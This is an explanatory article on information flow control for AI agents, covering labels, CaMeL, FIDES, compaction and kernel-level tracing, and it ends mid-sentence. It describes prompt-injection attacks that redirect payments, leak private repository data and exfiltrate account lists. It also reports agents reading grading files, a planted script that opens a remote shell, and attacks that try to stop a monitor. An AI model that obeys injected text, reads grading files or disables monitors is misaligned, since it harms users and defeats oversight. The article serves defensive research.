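# Information flow control for AI agents: telling model-influenced actions from human ones

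## What a label records, and what counts as model influence

Information flow control (IFC) is a family of computer-security techniques that label data and programs, carry the labels along as programs use the data, and check them before an action takes effect. Researchers developed its foundations in the 1970s, using classified files and the people cleared to read them as the standard example. In the last few years, several groups have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that pass a task to a large language model (LLM) and then read files, run commands or contact websites according to the model's output. Labels might also show which commands on a computer an AI model influenced and which came from a person, so that the owner could apply stricter rules to the ones the model influenced.

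Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a project's build. The agent rewrites the project's Makefile, a text file that lists the commands for compiling the program, and the developer ends the session. The next morning, the developer opens a terminal and types `make`, a standard program that runs the commands in the Makefile. These commands start the compiler, delete a folder of old files, and run a script that downloads a library. The developer started all of this by typing one word, but a model wrote the commands the day before, and the agent is no longer running.

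Ordinary system logs show the developer as the originator of the download, because the developer's account started `make`, which started everything else. That is accurate but leaves out the model. The text of the commands doesn't show who wrote them either, since `rm -r build` is the same whether a person or a model wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence and not from content alone. Determining who originated the download requires a record of where the Makefile's contents came from, and that record has to last until the next day.

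### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave labels the mathematical form that most later systems use. Every file, program variable or user belongs to a security class, which later authors usually call a label. The relation now written A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The join operator, written A ⊔ B, gives the label of anything a program computes from information labelled A and information labelled B.

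Denning justified the properties of both the flow relation and the join by considering how data can be copied. The relation has to be transitive because if a program may copy a value from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, a ban on copying from *a* to *c* achieves nothing. The join of two labels has to be at or above both. Otherwise a program could store *a* + *b* where it may not store *a*, and when *b* is zero the sum is *a*. The join also has to be the lowest such label, because a program that may write *a* and *b* separately into a file may as well be allowed to write something computed from both. The relation is only a partial order, so some labels are not ranked against each other. For example, medical data may not flow into a financial record, financial data may not flow into a medical record, and a document that draws on both gets a label above each. A finite set of labels with such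 an order, a join and a lowest element forms a lattice.

An integrity label records which sources have influenced something. The simplest integrity lattice has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, while untrusted data may not go where trusted input is required. A join (⊔) is T only if every label in it is T, so a report that combines a company's own figures with a stranger's web page is untrusted as a whole. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer version that replaces the two values with the set of people who might have written to the data. Its join is set union, because anyone who could have shaped an input could have shaped the result.

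A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and the join of two labels is their intersection. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers email for a user named Alex. Priya has sent Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco, who wants the figures, has also emailed Alex. After the agent reads both messages, anything it drafts has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own authority.

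Confidentiality and integrity labels mirror each other, but Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that a program can damage integrity without any outside contact, simply by computing the wrong answer. This difference matters for language models because a record of sources will not reveal such an error.

### Flows that copy data and flows that do not

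The usual standard for a labelling system is noninterference, which means that changing a restricted input must not change an unrestricted output. For confidentiality, an observer who sees only public results must see the same results whatever the secret was. For integrity, an attacker who rewrites every untrusted input must not be able to change anything marked trusted.

Information can violate this by two routes. An explicit flow copies a value, or something computed from it, from one place to another:

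```
note := web_page
report := note
```

A system handles this by giving `report` the label of `web_page`. An implicit flow works through the choice of which step runs. This one adapts Denning's example:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

Anyone who reads `b` afterwards knows whether `a` was zero, even though nothing copies `a` into `b`. The information flows even when `a` is 5 and the assignment never runs.

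Skipped assignments are hard to track for any system that monitors programs as they run. The monitor can keep a label for the program's current position, raise it on entering the `if`, and apply it to whatever the branch writes. But when the program skips the branch, there is no write to label. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this happens because confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could make, and a monitor observes only one. The monitor can keep the raised label for the rest of the run, which accounts for skipped assignments but leads to label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until nearly everything carries them. Taint tracking, the form of IFC with less overhead that follows data as programs copy and compute on it, usually ignores implicit flows.

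Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this gap in CaMeL, an agent system in which a model writes code for a label-tracking interpreter to run. Their program tests a secret bank balance and, if the balance is high, skips an assignment to a public variable. The variable keeps its public label even though its value now reveals whether the balance is high. A later line tests the variable and sends an email that the policy should have stopped.

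The two routes are harder to tell apart when a language model is in the path. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls a flow through a model explicit when fragments of the input appear in the output, possibly transformed, and implicit when the input steers the agent's decision without appearing in the result. For example, a web page that says "use the other compiler" may influence the model's next command without any of its words appearing there. There is also no program text to analyse, because no code describes what the model does with its prompt, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Sightline*. The cautious approach is to give the model's output the join of the labels on everything in the prompt. This join, called the agent's context label, can only overstate what influenced the output. In model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, Xu and colleagues found that 12–14% of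 the inputs inserted into prompts never reached the output.

Noninterference needs adjusting because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of outputs instead of single outputs, and they ignore whatever an observer could learn from a program's failure to finish. They give machine-checked proofs that this version of the property holds for every program in a small language for writing agents. Labels can therefore give a guarantee about agents that generate and run code inside an interpreter that tracks every step, which a developer's computer does not do.

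### Changing labels and enforcing them

Early systems relied on a central authority to relax labels. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) introduced decentralized information flow control (DIFC), which lets each owner label their own data and hold the right to remove those labels. When a result draws on several owners' data, all of them must agree to its release.

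Declassification is an authorized relaxation of a confidentiality label. In one of Myers and Liskov's examples, a trusted program strips the names from patients' records and relabels the rest so that researchers may read it. Endorsement is the counterpart for integrity. Someone with the authority to do so marks influenced data as trusted for a stated purpose. A developer who reads the agent's Makefile line by line and approves it endorses it.

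Labels restrict an agent only if a reference monitor enforces them. The monitor checks every relevant action against the policy, and programs cannot bypass it. The labels also need protection, because they can't control an agent that can edit them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other firms, counts the labels and the machinery that carries them among the parts that must be trustworthy.

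### Untrusted data and model output are different sources

Most IFC for agents is designed to stop prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email steer the agent that reads it. These systems check whether untrusted data influenced the model, not whether a model influenced the action, and the answers often differ.

Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the LLM itself are trustworthy, and they count a tool call as safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a command shell for agents, makes the same assumption and uses the same test. Microsoft's sample policy for posting a chat message allows the call outright because it "was generated in a trusted context". In all of these designs the model passes on the labels of its inputs and adds none of its own. This rule works well against laundering, in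 which untrusted content loses its label when the model rewrites it. In *SPA* (2026), a system for long-running agents, a summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity.

In the Makefile example, the developer's request is trusted. If the agent has read only the project's own files, and the system treats those as trusted too, the rule labels the context and the edit T, and the Makefile stays T. By the next morning, the file has no mark to check. This is correct for a defence against outsiders, but useless for detecting the model's influence on the build. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, but their labels do not record such mistakes.

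A system can distrust the model without recording which actions came from it. *APPA* (2026) treats the LLM as wholly untrusted, meaning that no safety check depends on its good behaviour. But it computes labels from the streams of information that enter the agent's session, so an action's label does not necessarily record that the action came from a model.

To get that record, a system has to make the model a labelled source, as a stranger's web page already is. Xu and colleagues list both conventions among existing program analyses: some merge the labels of a model's inputs into its output, and others treat the output as a source of taint in itself. Only the second convention marks a model that has read nothing but trusted text. The two marks can sit side by side on the same file, since they record different things:

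| What happened to the Makefile | Untrusted source? | Model output? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits it by hand | no | no |
| The developer pastes in a script that a stranger wrote by hand | yes | no |
| The agent edits it after reading only trusted project files | no | yes |
| The agent edits it after reading a stranger's web page | yes | yes |

Existing systems place the source at different points. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy name the agent program. The line `source AGENT = exec "claude"` labels any process that runs a program of that name, and the label then spreads to the files and other processes that process affects. This is easy to implement but imprecise, because a command that a person typed into the agent's window and the agent passed on unchanged would also carry the label. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exchange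 with the model. It reads the agent's traffic just before encryption and just after decryption, recognises prompts and responses by keywords, and attaches an identifier to the thread that sent the prompt. This comes closer to marking the model itself, although anything else that thread does afterwards also gets the identifier.

### The Makefile, step by step

The smallest lattice that works here has two values, *human* and *model*, with *human* ⊑ *model*. The join of *human* with *human* is *human*, and every other join is *model*. Noninterference here means that changing what the model wrote must not change anything labelled *human*. The handoff rules below come from Bao and colleagues, but use these two values instead of identifiers.

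1. The developer's request starts as *human*. The model's reply is *model*, and the agent process that receives it becomes *model*.
2. The agent writes the Makefile. A write passes the process's label to the file, so the Makefile goes from *human* to *model*, including the lines that the agent left alone.
3. The agent exits, and the label stays with the file. Kim and colleagues, for instance, store labels in the file's own metadata so that later sessions can read them.
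4. Next morning the developer's terminal is *human*. The developer types `make`, and the new process inherits *human* from its parent. The `make` program on disk is *human* too. Up to this point everything is human-originated.
5. `make` opens the Makefile. Opening a file passes its label to the process, and *human* ⊔ *model* is *model*.
6. `make` starts the compiler, the deletion and the download. Each inherits *model*, and so does every file they write.

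If a developer runs `make` and the build opens a file labelled *model*, the build and the program it produces are both labelled model-influenced, even though the developer decided to run it. A log that recorded the label at each step would show that the process was *human* until it opened the file and *model* afterwards, which is better than giving the whole process a single label.

In Zheng and colleagues' formulation, a label on an object means that information from the source *may* have reached it. If the agent had only corrected a comment in the Makefile, every process in the build would still carry *model*, even though the build would have run exactly as before. The value *human* is a stronger claim because it means that no model output is among the inputs. It holds only if the system tracked every route information could take and nothing on the disk had come from a model before the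 tracking began.

Some kinds of influence leave little to track. `make` decides what to recompile by checking which files exist and how recent they are. If the agent deletes one compiled file without touching the Makefile, the next `make` will rebuild that file because of what the agent did, but the deleted file can no longer carry a label. This is another form of Denning's skipped assignment. A system could catch it by also labelling the folder, but it would then mark every program that looks inside.

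### Attributing an action and restricting it

An investigator could use such labels to trace where an action came from, and a monitor could use them to decide whether to permit an action before it happens.

Attribution needs specific labels that outlast the agent. The label *model* alone would be of little use to an investigator on a machine where agents work all day, so Bao and colleagues number the interactions. In one of their demonstrations, an agent wrote a script that opens a remote command line to an attacker and scheduled it to run hourly. An hour later, the system's scheduler, which is not a descendant of the agent process, ran the script. The label on the script's file led back to the exchange that had produced it, across 165 log entries. This is like the Makefile case, with a scheduler in place of the developer. However, the team has not yet measured how often the tool marks too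 much or misses a link. An investigator can tolerate a fair number of wrong marks, but must spend time discarding them.

A label can be used to restrict an action only if it is in place before the action takes effect, while the monitor can still refuse. *ContractWarden* (2026), a system that limits the damage agents can do, distinguishes its task from recording provenance because it aims to deny an action before the side effect occurs. In the rules of Zheng and colleagues, `block` refuses an operation in advance, while `kill` ends the process after the operation has gone through. Kim and colleagues hold an agent's file changes in a separate layer until the check is complete, but they check network requests before sending them, since nobody can recall data from a remote server.

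The monitor must also cover where the action happens. Zheng and colleagues' system enforces its rules only on the agent's process and its descendants. The developer's terminal is not one of them, so running `make` there the next morning would fall outside those rules. Bao and colleagues' tool could trace that build but cannot stop it.

Mistakes also do more harm here. A rule that forbids model-influenced processes to use the network would stop both the agent's downloads and the developer's build, the latter only because the model corrected a comment in the Makefile. Restricting actions therefore requires a policy that names the actions a model may not influence, and a person with the authority to endorse the Makefile when the policy blocks something harmless.

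## The view that the agent program should keep the labels

An agent program works in a loop. It sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The model can only request a call, and the program decides whether to carry it out. Several research groups have concluded that this program should keep the labels and enforce them.

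One reason is that the agent loop already gives every message a role (user, model or tool), so the program can identify which calls the model requested without reconstructing this from logs or network traffic. Each tool call also names the action and keeps its parts separate. With `send_message(recipient, message)`, for example, a policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing a message that quotes a web page. A monitor at a lower level of the system might capture only encrypted data going to a server.

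The program can also check the call before it runs. The check compares labels, so the wording of a malicious email can't change the result. Microsoft argues that this would let agents work with fewer interruptions. People who have to approve every important action stop paying attention. A label check could limit approval requests to calls that, for example, reveal information to a new reader.

### Two models and a set of variables

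The simplest way for the agent program to keep labels is to rely on the context label alone. But then a single untrusted email makes everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. Many designs avoid this by using the dual-LLM pattern, which keeps the email's text out of the main conversation.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and displays it. The privileged model sees only the two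 variable names. It may see the quarantined model's output only if the controller can verify that output, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

The pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values that pass through them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The document then goes to the attacker, although the privileged model never read the attacker's text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the Google DeepMind paper on CaMeL with pointing out this flaw. To fix it, the program has to label the values.

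### FIDES

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent planner that combines variables with labels. Suppose a user asks it to read the three newest emails and to create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The user's message and the agent's configuration count as trusted and public, so the context label starts at the bottom of the lattice.
2. The model requests `read_emails`. A wrapper around the tool can label each field of the result separately, because a sender's address that the mail server has authenticated may deserve more trust than the body.
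3. FIDES compares each field's label with the context label. If a field would leave the context label unchanged, its text goes into the conversation. Otherwise FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model can't decide whether to create an event without learning something about the emails. It can open a variable with `inspect`, which joins the email's label to the context and rules out many later calls. It can also call `query_llm`, which gives the email to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable.
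5. The planner can restrict that answer to yes or no, and then inspect it. FIDES records the type of the answer next to its label. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted yes or no, which carries at most one bit of an attacker's influence, and still refuse untrusted text.
6. If the answer is yes, a second `query_llm` extracts the date and the participants into another variable. The model requests `set_event` and gives that variable's name as the argument.
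7. FIDES replaces the name with the contents and checks the call before running it. The choice of tool has one label, and each argument has its own.

The strictest integrity policy requires all of those labels to be trusted, which would block this calendar event because its details come from an email. A looser policy checks only the choice of tool. It stops an email from making the agent call a different tool, but the email can still make the quarantined model return a wrong date. For confidentiality, a call may send an argument only to the readers listed in that argument's label.

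Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack in its environment and used GPT-4o as the model. An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 attacks, not counting cases that the benchmark scored wrongly. FIDES with its checks turned off carried out 21, because the model could still open variables and follow instructions in them. With the checks on, no attack succeeded. However, the team had marked a field as untrusted whenever any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were right from the start, an advantage that a deployed agent wouldn't have.

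Without attacks, the agents completed these percentages of the user tasks:

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With GPT-4o, FIDES averaged about 8 percentage points above the ordinary agent when both had to pass the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the lead grew to 16 points, and the travel score rose from 41% to 68%. The improvement suggests that much of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o mishandling the variables, and both models are now old. Other failures occurred because the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which an integrity policy is meant to prevent. The evaluation did not test the restricted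 answers of step 5.

Hiding data can also lead to worse decisions. One task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The model could see amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions, so it guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The labels were all correct and the agent broke no policy.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in March 2025. It separates control from data more strictly than FIDES, because the privileged model writes a whole program before the agent reads anything. For the request about Bob's document, the program might be:

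```
notes = find_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("document Bob wants", notes)
send_file(find_file(title), to=address)
```

Text in the notes can change the values of `address` and `title`, but it can't add or reorder steps. A custom interpreter runs the program in a restricted version of Python and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Since `address` comes from `notes`, the interpreter treats it as untrusted at the last line. Unless that address is already trusted under the user's policy, the interpreter can pause for the user's approval.

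*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original AgentDojo tests, at comparable task performance. Later reruns found similar security but larger losses in performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran CaMeL through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack, compared with 59 for the competitor. Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on, so the checks alone reduced completed runs by nearly half. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests defences against generated attacks, also found low attack success against CaMeL with newer models.

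Much of this security comes from planning before reading rather than from the labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that the program for the user's task would never contain. For example, an attack that tries to transfer money fails against a program that only summarises recent transactions. Labels are needed for the other 47, where the program already makes the kind of call the attacker wants.

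Planning first can also fail when the task itself lets data determine the agent's actions. In one case, CaMeL's planner was asked to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. It wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools ran. An attack succeeded when the policy checks were off.

The design becomes slower and harder to use as it grows. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that a single task may need a program, several rewrites after errors and extra calls to the quarantined model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents, protecting each agent caused most of the performance loss, and extending the protection across the group added a smaller loss.

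### Leaks through the agent's decisions

FIDES and CaMeL follow data more reliably than they follow decisions. Costa and colleagues show that their labelled loop can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Take the sequence of tool calls that an agent made, and treat it as a function *g* that turns the stored data before the calls into the stored data after them. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions of the stored data have the same public part. Explicit secrecy requires that

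```
if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)
```

The definition requires the same calls to produce the same public data whatever the secrets are. But *g* is fixed, so the definition doesn't cover cases where a different secret would have led the agent to make different calls.

Suppose an agent reads a confidential budget and refreshes a public dashboard only if the department has overspent. Anyone watching the dashboard can learn about the budget. FIDES labels the choice of tool, but its confidentiality policy checks the labels of arguments, and the refresh call has no arguments. Costa and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that full noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read anything secret, making the agent useless for many tasks. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out what an observer could learn from timing or the size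 of network packets.

Garby and colleagues reply that explicit secrecy is weakest in programs where data and control are interchangeable. Agents are such programs, because a model turns the text it reads into the next action. An attacker who controls some of that text can make the leak carry more than one bit. They also object that a deliberate gap is hard to audit. When a policy lets a yes-or-no answer through, a reviewer can't tell from the run whether the answer was the intended exception or a leak.

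They found a second leak in CaMeL besides the skipped assignment. When the policy stops a generated program, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another attempt. Whether the policy stops the program can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks that dependence. Each attempt can therefore reveal one bit, and an attacker can use the retry loop to extract the whole secret bit by bit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists side channels among CaMeL's gaps, along with manipulated output and CaMeL's trust in the user's initial prompt.

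Both of the following designs address the problem by putting the whole agent, including its retry loop, inside a language that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues did this with the LLMbda calculus, the small language for which they proved noninterference. The language also labels conversations with the model. If code in a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run, because the message's presence or absence would reveal the secret.

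Under rules this strict, a failed attempt that read untrusted data would taint every retry. Their agent, Randori, therefore rehearses on artificial data until its program works, and only then uses the real tools. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. These attacks got past the labels because Randori lets the planning model endorse some data in advance. Without endorsement the attack fails, but completed runs also fell from 36 to 30 with another model, Qwen3.7-plus.

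Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use an existing language instead. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, whose types specify what effects a program may have. Suppose a developer wants an agent to compile a bibliography using only entries from a particular database. The developer makes the database function the only source of values of type `Trusted Bib` and makes the function that writes the file accept only that type. If a program tries to write an invented entry, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

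ELBA handles IFC with LIO, an established Haskell library that raises a program's current label as the program reads data. An agent can start an isolated sub-agent, let it read a stranger's message, and receive the result as a labelled value without raising the agent's own label. Unlike a quarantined model, which has no tools, the sub-agent may keep using any tools that its label permits. ELBA completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies.

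The models in that comparison resisted every standard attack even without policies, so Zhou and colleagues ran a harsher test in which sub-agents received the attacker's text as their only instruction. Up to 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them in 735 runs for each of four models. This is better evidence for labels than the standard benchmark, because it measures what labels prevent after the model has failed. The policies still greatly reduced the number of completed tasks, from 523 to 351 with Claude Opus 4.7.

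### Microsoft's prototypes

Research systems can define their own tools, but commercial agents use tools from many suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for communication between agents and tools. Microsoft's 2026 prototypes attach labels to both the tool call and its result, using `_meta`, an MCP field for additional information. Programs that don't support labels can ignore the field. The server that provides a tool can also supply a policy that determines whether the agent program allows a call, denies it or asks the user.

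Microsoft and GitHub extended GitHub's MCP server in this way. The server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. This blocks a known attack in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks the agent to post information from a private one. Once the agent has read both, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy forbids it to post publicly. The labels are coarse, though. If a coding agent commits a Makefile to a private repository, the server labels the file as trusted when returning it, with no sign that a model wrote it.

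In the example of Alex's email, the order of reading matters. If the agent has read only Marco's question, it may still reply to him. Once it has also read Priya's sales figures, the context label narrows to {Alex}, and the program has to ask Alex before sending Marco anything the agent drafts. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply by itself. The check doesn't depend on what the reply contains. A reply of only "I'll get back to you on Monday" would have the same label as one that quotes the figures, because the agent wrote both after reading Priya's message.

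GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has experimental support for this kind of context label. It updates the label after every tool result and attaches the label to the next call, but it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents, adds variables and a quarantined model, as in FIDES.

Microsoft offers a gateway that adds labels for servers that provide none. Someone still has to describe each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and write or choose a policy. A program could instead infer labels from a tool's existing annotations, for example by treating all output from a tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted. Microsoft reports no test results for these prototypes.

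### When a summary replaces the conversation

When a conversation grows longer than a model can process at once, the agent program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Under FIDES's rules, the summary of an untrusted conversation would also be untrusted.

However, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in two widely used agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message, even though a model had written it, partly from documents by strangers. Anyone who then used the roles in the conversation to separate human input from model output would mistake the summary for human input.

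The mistake matters for systems such as Progent, which uses a model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls. In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain information. After a compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Progent's policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it worked from the summary, but never when it worked from the user's own messages. In a follow-up with 80 runs, the agent sent the money to the attacker 33 times under policies based on the summary.

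Better summaries help only with some attacks. When the attacker's text was an instruction to the model, newer models flagged it in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address. They rarely flagged an account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that sees only text and not who wrote it. If such a system accepts genuine records with probability p_L and forged ones with probability p_A, then

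```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well any test could tell the two kinds of text apart. If the forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, the right-hand side is zero, and the system accepts both equally often.

Their solution records who wrote the text. The program attaches a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives and keeps those messages word for word through every compaction. The policy generator receives only these messages, while the agent continues to work from the summary. In 40 attacked episodes, no attacker action succeeded while the agent was reading the summary. The code acts as an integrity label that the agent can't forge as long as it has no access to the keys.

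OpenAI made a simpler change in October 2026. The component of Codex that reviews actions now attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built their own version of this filter, which worked as well as the codes within a single process but accepted copied user messages from files that the agent could edit.

CaMeL depends less on the conversation because it attaches permissions to values, but 3 of 36 banking attacks still succeeded against it after compaction. Agents that save notes for later sessions face a similar problem, because a short note can omit that its content came from a stranger's web page. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing the source and trust level with every note, so that summarised information never has more authority than its source had.

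### After the tool call

All of these designs need to know what a tool does. In FIDES, each tool has a known set of data that it may read and a known set that it may write. After a call, all the data the tool may write gets the join of the call's label and the labels of all the data it may read. This is manageable for `send_message` or `set_event`. But a coding agent usually has a tool that runs shell commands, and the files that `make` reads and writes depend on the Makefile. The agent program could assume that `make` may read and write every file, but then after one untrusted input it would have to label the whole disk untrusted.

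It could also try to judge the command from its text, as the permission rules of some coding agents do. Zhou and colleagues describe why this is fragile. In March 2026, a bug in Claude Code let forbidden commands through if they followed another command on the same line, because the program checked only the first command against its list. A rule against reading a certain file also fails if the agent opens the file from Python. With `make`, even a perfect reading of the command would not help, because the one word the agent submits contains none of the commands that will run.

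ELBA and Randori avoid the problem by giving the agent no shell. Their tools are functions inside the language, and Garby and colleagues note that a tracking guarantee covers only what is tracked. A developer who wants an agent to build and test ordinary software can't easily do without a shell.

In the Makefile example, the agent program sees the call that edits the file and could record that a model wrote it. If the agent then runs `make` itself, the program sees that call too, but not the commands `make` starts. When the developer runs `make` the next morning, there is no tool call to check. Kim and colleagues' command shell and Zheng and colleagues' monitor follow an agent's commands further because they observe the programs those commands start.

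## The view that the operating system should keep the labels

Unlike the agent program, the operating system can detect every command that `make` starts, because a program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact a website. The commands that compile, delete and download in the Makefile example all make system calls, whether the agent started the build or the developer started it the next morning. Several research groups have therefore built trackers that work at this level.

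The case for keeping the labels in the operating system is strongest for actions that the agent's own log misses. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that such a log records nothing smaller than a single action. If the agent runs a script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log shows the command but not which files were read or where they were sent. The log is also only as reliable as the agent program that writes it. System calls cover the agent's direct actions, those of the scripts it runs, and those caused by injected instructions. Bühler and colleagues recorded a coding agent's system calls on 77 tasks, running each one three times. Even among tasks where all three runs passed the tests, the agent did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%.

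A tracker in the kernel is also hard for the agent to switch off. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, a monitor that runs under a separate user account and attaches to an agent without changing the agent's code. The team tried 15 attacks that told the agent to find the monitor's process and stop it, running them with four different models, and none of the attacks disabled the monitor. Labels kept this way are safe from an agent without administrator rights.

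However, a system call doesn't show why a program made it. The kernel can record that a process wrote to a file, but not that a model's reply led to the write. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that a connection to a model provider shows that a process communicates with a model, not that the process acts on the machine. The connection alone therefore doesn't distinguish a chat window from an agent. The tracker has to connect the model's replies to the system calls that result from them.

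### Matching by ancestry, timing and text

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes this connection by matching two records after the fact. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. The agent's exchange with the model is encrypted on the network, so some of these programs attach to the functions in the encryption library where the text is still readable. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections.

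An ordinary program then looks for three signs that a model's reply led to an event: the process behind the event descends from the agent, the event follows the reply within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and a file name, web address or command from the reply reappears in the system call. A second language model reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

In one test, the agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README directed it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model flagged as inconsistent with the agent's task.

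That attack took place within one session and under the agent's own process, but in the Makefile example the developer runs the build separately. To keep the volume manageable, AgentSight's filter discards events from every process that doesn't descend from the agent, so it would never record that build. A wider filter would not fix this, because the build starts hours after the time window has closed. The name "Makefile" appears in both the model's reply and the system call that opens the file, but many projects have a file of that name. Bao and colleagues object that similar text can only suggest that two records concern the same file. The text can also fail to match when there is a real connection, as when the agent runs `make` itself and the commands that follow don't appear in the model's reply.

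### Labels that stay on the file

Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe, the source of the handoff rules in the Makefile example, records the connection when it arises. It reads the exchange with the model at the same point as AgentSight and finds prompts and responses by keywords that appear near the start of a message in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats. The kernel code therefore doesn't need the whole message, which helps because an eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack memory. A program outside the kernel reassembles the full text later.

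When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe takes the next number in a rising sequence as the chain identifier. It attaches this number to the thread that sent the prompt and to the encrypted connection. Several exchanges with the model can belong to the same chain. From there, the identifier moves only when one of these system calls hands something over:

| System call | The identifier passes from | to |
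|---|---|---|
| `fork`, `clone` (start a new process or thread) | the parent | the child |
| `write` | the process | the file |
| `openat` (open a file) | the file | the process |
| `execve` (run a program) | the program's file | the process |
| `connect`, `sendmsg` | the process | the socket, one end of a connection |
| `recvmsg` | the socket | the receiving process |

Earlier operating systems with labels, such as Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, also passed them between processes and files, but applications had to declare the labels. These systems couldn't detect that an encrypted message contained a request to a model. AgentLoupe detects such requests, so labelling can start there without changes to the applications.

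Bao and colleagues' first demonstration, the hourly script mentioned earlier, shows why the label has to stay on the file. The scheduler is cron, a Linux service that starts jobs at set times according to a file called the crontab. Suppose the chain identifier is 12:

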